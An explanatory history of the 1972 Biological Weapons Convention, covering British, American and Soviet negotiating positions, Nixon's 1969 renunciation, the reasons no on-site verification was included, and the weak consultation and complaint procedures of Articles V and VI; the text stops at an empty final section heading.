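# The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and why it was drafted without verification provisions

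## What does the convention ban, and how was it agreed between 1968 and 1975?

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological and toxin weapons. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva between 1968 and 1971. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first treaty to prohibit an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, and by January 2021, 183 states had accepted it as binding law. The convention has no inspectors. Under its terms, a member state that suspects another of cheating can do little more than ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council.

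### What the text forbids

The convention covers both biological agents and toxins. A biological agent, usually a bacterium or a virus, works by infection, multiplying inside the person, animal or plant it reaches. A toxin is a poison produced by a living organism, or a synthetic copy of one. It does not multiply in the victim, so it harms only those exposed to it and cannot start an epidemic.

Article I sets a test for what is banned instead of listing forbidden germs. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, calls this test a criterion of type, quantity and purpose. States parties promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that lack a justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic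 work means preventing disease, as vaccines do, and protective work includes masks, filters and decontamination.

A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but the ban covers the same bacteria in the amount a bomber force would need. The American stockpile of 1970 included 220 pounds of anthrax, more than any vaccine programme seems likely to need. Most microbiological agents and equipment are dual-use, with both peaceful and military applications, so a flat ban on dangerous microbes would have shut down much of medicine. Because the convention judges purpose instead, whether there has been a breach can depend on what somebody intends to do with a culture.

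Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for small amounts. Article II requires each state party to destroy any banned items it holds or divert them to peaceful purposes. Article III forbids passing them on or helping anyone else to get them, and Article IV requires states to enforce the ban at home.

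Article I does not list research or the use of biological weapons among the activities it bans. The prohibition starts at development, and Tuzmukhamedov reads the text as allowing research on defence against biological weapons. The drafters left use to an older treaty, the Geneva Protocol, which the convention reaffirms. States parties have since declared at several review conferences (the meetings held about every five years to examine how the convention is working) that any use of biological weapons would in effect violate Article I.

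### What the Geneva Protocol had left open

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It came out of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade. The original proposal covered only poison gas, and Poland suggested adding bacteriological methods. Most governments and legal scholars now regard the Protocol as customary law, which binds even states that never joined it, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026). Its authority was weaker in the 1960s, and the United States had not yet ratified it.

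The Geneva Protocol's larger weakness was its scope. In September 1969 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who was then pressing Washington to give up germ weapons, wrote in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* that the Protocol did not prohibit research, development, testing or production (Meselson, 1969). A state could therefore stockpile plague bacteria without violating it. Many states had also joined with reservations that kept their right to retaliate in kind, so Meselson described the ban as one on first use. These reservations gave states a reason to keep the weapons that the Protocol allowed them to produce.

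Governments had already tried once to restrict biological weapons more strictly than chemical weapons. The draft convention before the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 made the promise not to use gas "subject to reciprocity", but the promise not to use bacteria had no reservations. The conference failed, and the draft was never adopted. After the Second World War, biological weapons became one item in American and Soviet proposals for general and complete disarmament, which also failed. The UN General Assembly did not treat chemical and biological weapons as a separate subject until 1966.

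### Britain's proposal and the case for two treaties

The negotiations took place in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which included NATO members, the Soviet bloc and a group of non-aligned countries. In August 1969 it became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, with a larger membership.

On 16 July 1968 Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible for disarmament, told the committee that the Protocol was inadequate and that governments should handle chemical and biological weapons separately. He proposed a study by the UN Secretary-General for chemical weapons and a new treaty for biological ones. The British government later explained in a White Paper that going beyond the Protocol looked harder for chemical weapons and that international opinion on them was less clear. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological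 warfare policy, reproduces this explanation. Britain's short Working Paper on Microbiological Warfare followed on 6 August 1968. It contained no treaty text but called for the early conclusion of a convention banning production and possession as well as use.

Biological weapons were easier to ban than chemical weapons because they had few defenders. Armies had fought with gas and still included it in their plans, but American officials who reviewed the subject in 1969 knew of no country that considered biological warfare a vital or even an important part of its security. Negotiators could therefore pursue a biological ban while the argument over chemical weapons continued.

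Washington's first reaction was cool. On 3 July 1969 James Leonard, the head of the American delegation, read out a message from President Richard Nixon that did not mention the British idea. Leonard added that the Americans were "not clear in our own minds" whether a separate biological treaty was desirable. A sentence Nixon had approved about the "horror and revulsion" that such warfare arouses was lost before the message reached Geneva, and the delegation circulated a corrected text four weeks later. Washington sources attributed the omission to growing ambivalence over the whole issue, but it may have been an accident.

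Britain went ahead regardless, and on 10 July 1969 Mulley tabled the first draft convention. Article I banned use "in any circumstances", which removed the right of retaliation. Article II banned producing or acquiring microbes in types and quantities with "no independent peaceful justification", as well as research aimed at such production. The final treaty uses almost the same phrase. The draft also required parties to get rid of existing stocks within three months. It covered agents that cause death or disease "by infection or infestation", so it excluded toxins. It also included a complaint procedure and an undertaking to negotiate on chemical warfare next.

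The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and offered a draft that year. Many of the non-aligned members leaned the same way. Supporters of a single treaty argued that the Geneva Protocol had banned the use of both in one text, and that separate treaties would weaken that link. Governments that had given up biological weapons, which they valued less, might never give up chemical ones. A joint treaty also kept the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam on the agenda, which no doubt suited Moscow.

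The worry about chemical weapons was reasonable. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, told the National Security Council in November 1969 that chemical and biological warfare "should not be put together", because people who opposed one went on to oppose the other, and the United States needed chemical weapons for deterrence. Laird wanted to separate the two partly because it would protect the chemical arsenal. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) includes the minutes of the meeting.

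### Nixon's renunciation

Laird had started the American review. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, with concerns about the structure of the chemical and biological programmes and the government's public posture on them. Kissinger agreed, citing "increasing public concern" in his advice to the president, and on 28 May he ordered a study. *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969) asked an interagency group to examine the threat, the possible uses of the weapons, testing and stockpiling, the line between lethal and non-lethal agents, and the American position on arms control, including whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The report was due on 5 September. The Pentagon's contribution came late, and Kissinger extended the deadline by a month.

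By the end of October the study, known as NSSM 59, had narrowed the choices on biological weapons to four. The United States could keep a full arsenal, keep only incapacitating agents (which sicken without usually killing), do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. According to the Office of the Historian's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, the Pentagon's civilian leadership recommended the defence-only option, and every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who were alone in supporting an offensive programme.

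The military case against the weapons was that nobody could confine their effects to a target area or predict them well. They would also be redundant in an all-out nuclear war and slow as a means of retaliation, because a government would first have to notice that an outbreak was an attack, then deliver its own agents, and then wait for people to fall ill. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, put the delay at perhaps two weeks of incubation and another two weeks to retaliate. Incapacitating agents offered an advantage only to a country that struck first, against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate. The agents also decayed in storage, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year.

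General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the opposing case at the council meeting of 18 November. He argued that the programme deterred attack and was cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could begin production in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Without biological weapons, he said, the United States could answer a germ attack only with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons. Wheeler did not press the argument, and later in the meeting he said that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological than about chemical weapons and would like a minimal programme directed at defence. Laird said that biological warfare had no deterrent quality.

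The staff raised the risk of proliferation only indirectly in the October summary, describing the agents as "relatively inexpensive" and judging that virtually any industrial nation could produce them. A country that already relied on nuclear weapons had little to gain from legitimizing a cheap substitute. Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, had supplied studies on the weapons' high risk and limited utility. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) documents that the president's scientific advisers had also recommended renouncing all offensive biological warfare and destroying the stocks.

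Public pressure also mattered, though probably more to the timing of the decision than to its substance. Criticism of the programmes had grown with the Vietnam War, and DuBridge wanted wide publicity for any renunciation, to counter what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Nixon told the council that public relations were "very important". The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff on it and make the point that President Lyndon Johnson could not have managed it. Renunciation could bring political credit, and the military review had found little to lose by it.

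On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce lethal biological weapons and all other methods of biological warfare, even in retaliation. The United States asked nothing of the Soviet Union in return. Nixon's public reasons were that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

The internal order issued the same day was more precise. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) limited the biological programme to research and development for defensive purposes such as immunisation, and required Laird to recommend how to dispose of the existing weapons. It still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of the agents that officials needed to understand to plan defences. The CIA was to keep watching other countries' programmes. Nixon kept the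 chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation, extended the promise of no first use to incapacitating chemicals but not to tear gas or herbicides, and undertook to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. The order also ended the use of the term "chemical and biological warfare" in government papers, as Laird had wanted.

It also committed the United States to the "principles and objectives" of the British draft, which Mulley had first tabled on 10 July 1969 (Kissinger's text dates it 26 August). According to the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Washington could support the British draft only if it adopted a defence-only policy, and would have to oppose it under any other. Even so, no agency wanted to accept the text as it stood, and verification was among the open questions. The talking points also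 noted that, with a research base and the Pine Bluff factory in readiness, the country could quickly resume producing agents for offensive use. But by July 1970 Laird was planning to halve the research budget to about $10 million a year and to hand over both Pine Bluff and the army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to the health department.

The November decision had not settled the status of toxins, which come from living things but act like chemicals. Within weeks the agencies were disagreeing over whether the chemical or biological half of the new policy applied. The dispute concerned modest stocks of 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin from staphylococcus bacteria, and research samples of shellfish poison and snake venom. DuBridge thought toxins were chemical agents because they do not replicate. The Joint Chiefs wanted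 to keep the option of producing them by either biological or chemical means. The Pentagon's civilian leaders favoured research into chemical synthesis, which the United States could not yet do.

A rule based on the method of manufacture would have had the odd effect of banning a toxin made from a bacterial culture but allowing the same toxin made in a chemical plant. On 20 February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons however they were made. The convention later also covered toxins "whatever their origin or method of production".

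A Senate committee found in 1975 that, despite the president's orders, the CIA had kept a small store of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

### From the Soviet shift to entry into force

The deadlock in Geneva continued after Nixon's decision. Throughout 1970, and again when the committee reconvened in early 1971, the Soviet delegation maintained that chemical and biological weapons were inseparable. Then on 30 March 1971 it submitted a draft convention covering only biological weapons and toxins.

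Michael Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff, assessed the change the same day in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* (1971). He wrote that the Soviet text looked very similar to the British one and amounted to a substantial shift towards the American position. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, had earlier hinted that such a shift would be possible once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. Guhin inferred that Moscow now expected ratification in the "not too distant future" and was acting on that assumption, with a commitment to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons as part of the bargain.

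This was a same-day inference from a diplomatic hint, and it is better evidence of American expectations than of the debate in Moscow. If Soviet leaders were counting on early ratification, they were disappointed, because the Senate did not consent to the Protocol until December 1974. Still, the explanation fits the order of events and the text that followed, which included concessions to those who had wanted a single treaty. The preamble calls the ban a "first possible step" towards a ban on chemical weapons, and Article IX obliges states parties to keep negotiating for one.

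After the Soviet bloc gave its support, agreement took four months. On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, the latter with six allied states, submitted separate but identical drafts. *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, from CBW Events, lists a *Financial Times* report of 6 August on the refusal of Britain, whose idea the convention had been, to sponsor the draft. By 11 August Britain and Canada were proposing changes. The superpowers' text added toxins to Mulley's draft, dropped the explicit ban on use and the ban on research aimed at production, and changed the complaint clauses.

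The committee sent the draft to the General Assembly, which approved it on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. Four more delegations later asked the UN secretariat to record them as in favour. The convention opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972. All three governments served as depositaries, which receive signatures and ratifications, so a state could join even if some other states did not recognise it.

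The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including those of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, so any of these three could delay it. The US Senate approved the convention and the Geneva Protocol in December 1974, and the convention entered into force on 26 March 1975.

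## Why did the negotiators leave out on-site verification?

The documents do not support the usual explanation, which is that Britain proposed inspections and the Soviet Union got rid of them. That explanation is easy to believe because the Soviet government was so secretive. Gary Samore, who coordinated the American position on the convention in the late 1990s, gives it in *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty* (2021). He writes that the original British plan would have made countries identify facilities with potential weapons uses and accept inspectors from an international agency. In 1971, he says, Moscow agreed to join only without these provisions, and London and Washington gave way.

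Britain had ruled out on-site verification (a treaty right to inspect facilities on a state's territory) before the negotiations began. The British delegation wrote in paragraph 3 of its working paper of 6 August 1968 that verification, in the normal disarmament sense, "is not possible in either the chemical or the microbiological field". For biological weapons, it saw a choice between accepting new obligations without such verification and "doing nothing at all".

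Two later paragraphs may have caused the confusion. In paragraph 7 the delegation proposed that civil medical or health authorities should have access to research that might give rise to allegations, and that such research should be "open to international investigation if so required". In paragraph 8 it suggested that a body of experts under UN auspices might investigate allegations already supported by some evidence, but it did so "in the knowledge that strict processes of verification are not possible". Neither paragraph would have required governments to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors routinely.

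The drafts that followed did not provide for inspections either. In *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report to the National Security Council, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that the British draft of that year had a complaint procedure but no on-site verification. The group described the Soviet draft of September 1969, which also covered chemical weapons, as relying on "self-policing". In the spring of 1971, Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that neither the British nor the new Soviet draft provided for on-site verification. Ward (2004) also describes the finished convention as leaving verification to self-policing by its members.

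The Soviet Union's open dispute with Britain was over separating biological from chemical weapons. According to the American research organisation NTI, Soviet diplomats said this might intensify the chemical arms race. The Soviet draft of 1971 did omit Britain's provision for automatic investigation of alleged attacks, and a question in Hansard (1971) shows that one British MP tried to have it restored that November. The Soviet Union therefore weakened the complaint procedure, but it did not remove inspections, because nobody had included them in the first place.

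### What an inspector could have found

Inspectors usually need something to count or measure, and the British delegation argued on technical grounds that biological weapons offered very little. The organisms had medical and veterinary uses, and a state could produce them "quickly, cheaply and without special facilities", in an established laboratory or in makeshift premises. An inspector would have learned almost nothing from finding anthrax bacteria at a vaccine institute, and could not have ruled out production elsewhere if there were none.

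Measuring quantities of agent would not have helped much. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that a small weight could infect hundreds of square miles. It also noted that the British had not tried in their draft to establish how much production or testing was consistent with defence, so an inspector would have had no agreed figure to check against.

American officials had trouble separating offensive from defensive research even in their own laboratories. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) records that on 30 October Kissinger asked how anyone could tell the two apart. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, said that the United States would need offensive weapons to test its defences. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, suggested that a defensive programme would leave out engineering development, and Edward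 Proctor of the CIA suggested that it would not prepare for mass production. A government could apply these last two rules to its own programme because it knew its own plans, but a foreign inspector would have had to infer those plans from the equipment.

The technical argument was stronger for cultures than for arsenals. Vannoy told the same meeting that commercial plants could not make biological weapons, because of the control and packaging requirements, and that a delivery and packaging system would be as hard to develop as the agents. He conceded that converting commercial plants might save some time in wartime. If he was broadly right, a country preparing for large-scale biological war would have needed specialised plants and places to test its weapons, and inspectors with wide access might have found some of them. The working paper dealt only with how easy it was to grow the organisms.

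### Access that neither superpower wanted

The political difficulty was that inspectors would have needed the right to enter universities, drug companies and military laboratories, since forbidden work could take place almost anywhere people handled microbes. Kissinger told Nixon that inspection could not be effective without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". Even the British, who wanted research to be open to public scrutiny, made an exception for national security and for industrial and commercial processes.

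The United States still had biological research to keep secret after Nixon's renunciation, which allowed defensive work to continue. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) recommended an interagency committee to decide which parts of the biological and toxin research needed classification. It also recommended continued efforts to have the committee in Geneva adopt the British draft of the treaty.

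Soviet resistance to intrusive inspection, the usual explanation, was real and probably influenced what Britain thought worth proposing. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’*, draws on John Walker's history of British policy, which uses the government's archives. A chemical ban was out of the question without intrusive verification, and Zanders suggests that Soviet opposition to such verification may have helped persuade planners in London that a separate biological treaty had a better chance. But nobody tested the Soviet position on biological inspections by asking for them, and Zanders lists a Western refusal to consider verification measures among the causes of the deadlock in early 1971.

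### British doubts and the British answer

According to Zanders, several senior officials in London continued to express serious misgivings about the lack of any suggestions for verification. In December 1968, a researcher at the International Institute for Peace and Conflict Research in Stockholm wrote to Meselson that the Ministry of Defence also strongly opposed Mulley's initiative. The researcher tentatively guessed that the ministry disliked the pressure further talks would put on American policy, so its opposition may have had little to do with inspections.

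An official in the disarmament department of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) gave the fullest British defence of the decision in another letter to Meselson, dated 24 October 1969. Responding to the charge that the lack of verification was a "fatal defect" in the British draft, the official wrote that Britain did not claim to be providing a verification system and that an unverified ban was better than none.

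The official acknowledged in the letter that the complaint procedure could do little against secret production. Even if the Security Council agreed to an investigation without a veto, the evidence might be gone by the time the investigators arrived. Still, it would be much easier to check a charge against particular people at a particular place than to verify that nobody was doing anything illegal anywhere. An inquiry into an actual attack would have better prospects, because the pattern of disease might be fairly conclusive. A government that expected to be exposed if it used the weapons would have less reason to risk making them.

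The official was not very worried about the superpowers, which had "far more effective ways of committing suicide". He or she worried more about countries without nuclear weapons, which might take an interest in a "poor man's bomb" if the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded in stopping the spread of nuclear arms. Those countries would not sign a biological convention unless the superpowers joined it, so getting the United States and the Soviet Union to sign mattered more to Britain than inspecting their laboratories. This is a reasonable argument for an imperfect treaty, but it assumes that neither superpower would want biological weapons.

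### Washington's change of mind

The United States was at first the harshest critic of Britain's idea of a treaty without verification. In consultations during 1968, American officials told the British that they vehemently opposed it and would feel obliged to attack any such proposal. The two governments compromised on a paper that merely encouraged further study, so Britain submitted no treaty text that August. The American delegation at Geneva then wanted to delay drafting until a working group had reported on the possibilities of verification. The researcher in Stockholm thought this might be a way to stall until everyone forgot the subject, or to get other countries to accept separate treatment of biological weapons.

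By the autumn of 1969 the officials reviewing American policy expected to give up most of the biological programme with or without a treaty, and this changed how they weighed the treaty. At the meeting of 30 October, William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would be a "less acute" issue if the United States limited itself to research. Richard Pedersen, also from the State Department, added that once the United States had limited its programme unilaterally, it could argue for the treaty by pointing to what it would gain. Kissinger wanted this offered as an argument for the British draft.

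The argument was that if the United States had no biological weapons either way, a treaty that restrained even a few countries would be a gain, whether or not anyone could verify it. A rival might cheat on the treaty and keep an arsenal, but without a treaty it could keep the same arsenal openly, and so could every other country. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group made this point in its November report, writing that American security would be "no more endangered" under the British agreement than without one.

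The group also listed two disadvantages. The United States would lose options it might want later, although the British draft had an escape clause. Accepting an unverifiable treaty also "would weaken our ability to resist similar obligations in other arms control contexts". Washington demanded verification in other negotiations, where much more was at stake, and did not want the Soviet Union to cite a biological treaty as a precedent against it.

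In the spring of 1971, Kissinger reported that all agencies considered the complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". Secretary of State William Rogers had written to Nixon on 23 April that the Joint Chiefs, who alone had favoured keeping an offensive programme in 1969, had helped to prepare the negotiators' instructions. Kissinger and Rogers both stressed the advantage of binding other countries to a policy that the United States had already adopted alone.

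The best available system may still be a bad one, and a government can always refuse to sign a treaty it cannot verify. Kissinger's "hence" is therefore justified only if undetected cheating would do little harm, which is why the memorandum also mentions the weapons' "questionable utility". The phrase "these particular weapons" addressed the worry about precedent by limiting the concession to arms that Washington did not value.

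There was no immediate outcry in Congress either. Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the Senate's arms control subcommittee, welcomed the joint American and Soviet draft in *Ban on Biological Weapons* (Muskie, 1971) the day after its submission. He had the full text, which contained no inspections, printed in the *Congressional Record*. His remarks discussed the hope that a chemical ban would follow but did not mention verification.

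### Why chemical weapons and missiles were different

The same governments would not accept an unverified ban on chemical weapons. On 27 August 1970, Leonard, the American delegate, supported the British biological draft and attacked the Soviet bloc's draft for a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons, partly because it lacked verification (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting*, 1970). Leonard said that photographs could not show what quantity of chemical agents or munitions a country had made. The United States would not be able to tell whether the Soviet Union had destroyed all its stocks or only a fraction, so Leonard argued that Moscow was asking for an "act of faith".

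By then the Soviet bloc had added a clause recognising the right to complain to the Security Council. Leonard called this inadequate for a ban on production and stockpiling, because grounds for complaint might go unnoticed "until it is too late". The objection applies equally to secret production of biological weapons. Britain's draft allowed for an investigation after a complaint, but somebody still had to discover grounds for complaining first.

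For Leonard, chemical and biological weapons differed in military value. One side's chemical weapons deterred the other from using its own, so a hidden stock could give a cheat a significant advantage. Biological weapons were too slow to serve that purpose, as the American review had already concluded. The two American arsenals reflected this difference. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, the United States held about 30,000 tons of mustard and nerve agents, but no large inventory of dry biological agents for use against people, and only eight aircraft spray devices to disperse them. American analysts believed that Soviet plans for general nuclear war assigned chemical warheads to about a third of the ground-launched tactical missiles and rockets.

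Leonard admitted that the United States did not know what adequate verification of a chemical ban would look like. Inspection was hard in both fields, so difficulty alone cannot explain why Washington accepted an unverified biological ban but refused an unverified chemical one.

Missiles mattered far more than biological weapons, but limits on them were easier to verify. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced their first agreements in May 1972, a month after the biological convention opened for signature. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, so each superpower could count the other's launchers without sending inspectors. Satellite photographs could not show what was growing in a fermenter, and the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had already concluded that the United States could not detect breaches of a biological ban by its own means alone.

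The State Department later turned the distinction into a general rule. *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of State (Rush)* argued in 1973 that the verification a treaty needed should depend on how useful the weapons were and how much risk a violation posed, weighed against the benefits of a political constraint. It proposed an initiative on chemical weapons, with measures more specific than the "minimal" ones in the biological convention but far less specific than those in SALT. It also repeated the earlier warning that a non-verifiable agreement could set an awkward precedent for SALT and other talks.

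### If a rival wanted the weapons

By this rule, the case for an unverified convention depended on the judgement that biological weapons had little military value. American officials had reached that judgement mainly by considering how the United States could use them. Leonard saw little use for them in retaliation, but he also called them "unquestionably weapons of mass destruction". These views are consistent because the weapons' slowness to take effect matters much less to a country that plans to strike first or in secret.

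At the October 1969 meeting, Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency said that the best use of biological weapons would be clandestine and that American experiments showed they would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. Admiral Vannoy thought they would be highly effective against civilians. He also warned that, after a strict nuclear arms control agreement, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability that it could not match. Biological weapons could therefore become more valuable as other arms control succeeded, while the ban on them remained just as hard to check.

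If a rival did value the weapons, most of the reasons for doing without inspections would look weaker. The organisms would be just as hard to find, but missing them would matter much more. The threat of an investigation after an attack might deter a small state with a reputation to protect, but would hardly deter a government that was keeping the weapons for a general war. Washington's argument from its own disarmament would still hold in a narrow sense, since a cheating rival would be no better armed than without a treaty. But even that argument would fail if trust in the convention led other governments to neglect their defences.

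American intelligence offered little reassurance about Soviet intentions. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group called its information on Soviet biological weapons "much less firm" than on chemical ones, and said the intelligence agencies agreed that Moscow had all the means to develop an offensive capability. The group thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to use biological weapons in an initial strategic attack but might be willing to use them later in a general war, and that Soviet planners probably considered them especially suitable for clandestine delivery. Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon eighteen months later contained no estimate of how the Soviet military rated the weapons. The Soviet Union went on to build a large biological weapons programme in secret.

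## What did Articles V and VI provide instead, and how have they worked?

Article V deals with consultations and Article VI with complaints to the Security Council. Neither guarantees that anyone will investigate.

### The two articles, clause by clause

Article V requires states parties "to consult one another and to co-operate in solving any problems" with the convention's objective or application. Any party can request consultations without presenting evidence, since the article covers misunderstandings as well as breaches. But the article sets no deadline and gives the requesting state no right to see laboratories or documents, so a suspected state can arguably meet its obligation by attending the consultations and denying any breach.

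The second sentence of Article V allows consultation through "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations". In its report to the General Assembly, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971) traced this sentence to a working paper by eleven of its members, including India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. The drafters did not specify the procedures, so states parties had to invent them later.

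Under Article VI, a state party that "finds" another in breach may lodge a complaint with the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and a request that the Council consider it. The article sets no standard of proof, and nobody assesses the evidence before it reaches the Council.

The Council "may" then start an investigation, but it does not have to. If it does, every state party, including the accused, must co-operate, and the Council must tell them the results. The article does not define co-operation, so the Council would have to settle what the investigators could visit. It also does not prescribe a penalty, which leaves any punishment to the Council's general powers under the UN Charter. A decision to investigate needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

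### What Britain had proposed

Britain had wanted a stronger procedure for a state that came under attack. Under Article III of its draft of 10 July 1969, which CBW Events reproduces in full, a party that believed somebody had used biological weapons against it could complain directly to the UN Secretary-General, submitting all the evidence it had. Britain also drafted a companion resolution asking the Secretary-General to investigate such complaints "without delay" and report to the Security Council. The Council would adopt this resolution in advance, so no vote would be needed between a complaint and an investigation.

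Every other complaint, including one about secret production or an attack on another state, had to go to the Security Council. The Secretary-General would investigate these only "if so requested by the Security Council".

Mulley, whom Zanders quotes, justified the distinction on the grounds that a victim would open its own territory to investigators, but in other cases they would have to enter countries that might well object. On 21 July an MP asked whether Britain could strengthen Article III so that action came before a complaint. Mulley answered that no inspection beforehand could guarantee the absence of illicit manufacture (Hansard, 1969). He added that one of the problems in the past was that nobody had investigated even afterwards.

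The Foreign Office had at first considered having the World Health Organization investigate attacks. The Minister of Health advised that this would be contrary to the organisation's constitution, and also wanted to keep the Vietnam War out of its conferences.

### An attack and a secret factory

Suppose a small state believes a permanent member of the Security Council has spread plague in one of its cities. Under the British system, the small state gives its evidence to the Secretary-General, who sends investigators without asking the Council. They examine patients, take samples and write a report. The accused state can veto any action the Council proposes in response, but it cannot stop the investigation, and the other Council members will have read the findings.

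A permanent member had one earlier chance to veto the whole arrangement, because the system could not work until the Council adopted the companion resolution. It would have had to use that veto before anyone had accused it of anything, which is politically harder than blocking an inquiry into a particular case.

If the small state suspected only that the permanent member was growing plague bacteria in a secret factory, its complaint under the British draft would go to the Security Council, where the accused could veto an investigation. Britain's draft was therefore no stronger than the final convention against secret production by a permanent member.

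Under the convention, both accusations follow the same course. The small state can ask for consultations, in which the accused denies the charge. It can then complain to the Security Council, where the accused can veto an investigation, so there may never be a report. Because the convention does not expressly ban use, the victim of an attack also has to argue that the attack proves illegal possession, although later declarations by review conferences have made this easier.

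The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. This safeguard is weak because Council members seldom insist on it. When the Council finally voted on a complaint under Article VI, in 2022, both the accuser and one of the accused took part.

### How Britain lost automatic investigation in 1971

The Soviet bloc's draft of 30 March 1971 contained no ban on use. Roshchin argued that states without biological weapons could not use them, so a ban on possession was enough. The draft therefore had no special procedure for a victim of attack. A state could ask the Security Council to consider a complaint about a breach of the disarmament obligations, but no action would follow automatically.

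Britain objected at once. On 6 April Henry Hainworth, its ambassador to the committee, called the procedure for complaints of use "probably the most effective deterrent against non-observance" in the British draft. On 22 April Lord Lothian, a Foreign Office minister, repeated the argument in the 1969 letter to Meselson that a government expecting exposure after an attack would have less reason to make the weapons. Lothian did not treat the choice of investigator as an issue of principle. Some delegations disliked giving the role to the Secretary-General, as they had in the talks on the 1970 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed.

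This was a sensible way to get some deterrence out of a treaty without inspections, but investigators in the victim's territory might establish that an outbreak was deliberate without being able to show who had caused it. Hainworth later said, correctly, that evidence of use would be very strong evidence that another state had broken the ban on production, but the victim would still need to identify that state.

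Other delegations were more worried about the veto. The United Arab Republic (Egypt) pointed out that some governments were on such bad terms that consultation between them would not work. Pakistan wanted a procedure that let the Council act quickly. On 20 July Nigeria's delegate said that a permanent member might use its veto "to delay or prevent investigation" and that the British draft was better at avoiding this.

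The Netherlands proposed a two-stage process. A body of experts or some other international organ would first establish the facts. The complaining state could then choose to take the findings to the Security Council. This would keep a complaint from becoming a political quarrel before anyone knew whether it was true. Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Sweden had also favoured separating fact-finding from political judgement, and Japan endorsed the idea at the end of August. The proposal left difficult questions open, including who would appoint the experts and whether an accused government would accept a finding by nationals of a hostile country.

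The identical American and Soviet drafts of 5 August kept the Soviet clauses on consultation and complaints unchanged, and Britain refused to co-sponsor the drafts. On 10 August, Hungary, Mongolia and Poland offered a partial remedy, a draft resolution declaring the Security Council ready to consider complaints immediately and take "all necessary measures" to investigate them. The resolution did not give fact-finding to a separate body, and it would not have stopped a permanent member from vetoing a particular inquiry.

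Hainworth argued for the British procedure again the same day. He added that it would reduce false accusations, because a state claiming to have been attacked would have to let investigators examine the evidence on its own soil. A state could much more easily accuse another of secret production without proof, which might lead to "recriminations and a hostile atmosphere".

By 28 September Britain had joined eleven other countries in sponsoring a revised text. It had won some changes on use. The preamble now expressed a determination to exclude completely the possibility of biological agents being used as weapons, and Article I included the British phrase "never in any circumstances", which the United Arab Republic had suggested restoring. A British proposal for helping victims of an attack returned as Article VII, in wording based on a Moroccan amendment. But states must assist only if the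 Security Council decides that a state has been exposed to danger, so a veto can block this too. Leonard told the committee that countries would be free to send help in the meantime.

The draft did not restore automatic investigation. On 19 November Greville Janner, the MP who wanted it restored, asked whether the government would seek this at the United Nations. According to Hansard, Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the draft was "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and that reopening the wording could endanger it. He also counted it a success that the text went "a considerable way" to meet British wishes. That was fair on the question of use, but Britain had given up automatic investigation, which its own delegation had called the chief deterrent.

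### Cuba's case against the United States

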